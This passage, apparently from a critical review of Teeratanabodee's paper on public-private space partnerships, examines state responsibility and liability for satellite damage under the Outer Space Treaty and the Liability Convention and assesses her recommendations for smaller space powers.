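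She recommends clear boundaries in each partnership and robust regulation with independent oversight, but does not say who would provide the oversight or how strict it should be. This matters because her chapter on China blames strict legal measures and close government supervision for holding back Chinese space companies. A government that applied her advice too strictly could lose the innovation it wanted from the partnership.

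### Who answers for a company's satellite

Her second concern is who is responsible when a company causes harm. For example, a British company's satellite, launched from Florida on an American rocket, could hit and destroy an Indian government satellite.

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, states bear international responsibility for their national activities in space, including those of companies, and must authorise and continually supervise them. Britain is therefore responsible for its company's conduct in space. The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) regulates the separate duty to pay compensation in more detail. This duty falls on the "launching State", meaning any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. The United States qualifies because the rocket left from Florida. Britain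 probably does too, since Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, reports that the prevailing interpretation treats a company's launch as an act of its home state.

India would still have to prove fault. Under Article III of the Liability Convention, a state pays for damage to another state's object in space only if the state itself, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. If the British company had ignored repeated collision warnings, India would have a decent case against Britain. If the satellite had broken down and drifted, the case would be much weaker because, as Pedrazzi notes, there are no clear standards of diligence in orbit. If the satellite had crashed into an Indian town, however, Article II would apply and India would not need to prove fault.

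India would make its claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year. If negotiations failed, either side could demand a claims commission, whose decision would be binding only if both had agreed to that. The company would owe India nothing under the convention, though Britain might recover money from it under British law. These rules are largely untested. By 2008 states had made only one claim under the convention, after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite fell on Canada in 1978. The Soviet Union paid about half of the roughly C$6 million that Canada wanted, without admitting liability.

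Teeratanabodee's practical conclusion, that states answer for their companies, agrees with the treaties, but her explanation of why is less reliable. After introducing the Liability Convention, she divides state responsibility into direct responsibility, for a state's own wrongful acts, and indirect responsibility, for those of private actors within its jurisdiction. These categories, which she takes from Puspita and Boydston's *Framing The Responsibility of Public-Private Partnerships (PPPs) on Space Technology* (2023), belong to general international law, though a reader could easily take them for the convention's own. She never mentions that the convention separates damage on Earth or to aircraft from damage to objects in space, where fault must be proved. This is a serious omission in a paper so concerned with debris, because the need to prove fault is a major reason the owner of a damaged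 satellite might get nothing.

She also says that a state may be indirectly responsible when it fails to prevent or punish a company's conduct. Article VI probably goes further, since on the prevailing reading Britain is responsible for its company's breaches even if it supervised the company properly. Pedrazzi, who reports this reading, had argued for the narrower one. She defines direct responsibility as arising from an "intentionally wrongful act", where Puspita and Boydston write "internationally wrongful act". This is probably a copying error, but it changes the meaning, because a state can break international law without intending to.

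### Her recommendations and the limits of the comparison

Teeratanabodee makes two broad recommendations, especially for small and middle powers. The first is to treat the private sector as essential when designing space policy. Governments should understand their own institutions and the size of their market. Only a very large market like the American one lets the government wait for companies to invent things and then choose among them. She expects most smaller countries to tell companies directly what they need, as Britain and China do, and to rely partly on foreign companies.

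A comparison of six countries can show how much arrangements vary and suggest reasons. The contrast between Japan and China, for instance, makes it plausible that past institutions determine which side now lacks expertise. But the comparison cannot show that partnerships make a country stronger in space. Russia has few partnerships and has declined, but it has also suffered from sanctions, corruption and unstable funding, and Teeratanabodee concedes that the lack of partnerships is only one cause. China is a harder case for her because she ranks it among the top three space powers while calling its commercial sector underdeveloped, so a strong private sector can hardly be essential everywhere.

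Official policies also show what governments intend more than what they do, and military contracts are often secret. She answers her question about consistency with the treaties mostly in general terms, without testing each country's laws against particular articles. None of the six countries is a small space power or in Southeast Asia, so she extrapolates her advice to smaller states from much larger programmes.

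The second recommendation is to prioritize domestic regulation, above all on sustainability. She wants rules that cover liability, responsibility and safety as well as licensing and registration, and that prepare companies with military contracts for their role in a war. This advice depends much less on the comparison, because Article VI already requires every state in the treaty to supervise its companies.

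She adds that smaller countries' rules should cover partnerships with foreign companies that are not entirely under their jurisdiction. The Liability Convention is a stronger reason for this than the one she gives. A government that pays a foreign company to launch its satellite counts as a launching state because it procured the launch, so it may have to pay for any resulting damage, even if it has never built a rocket.
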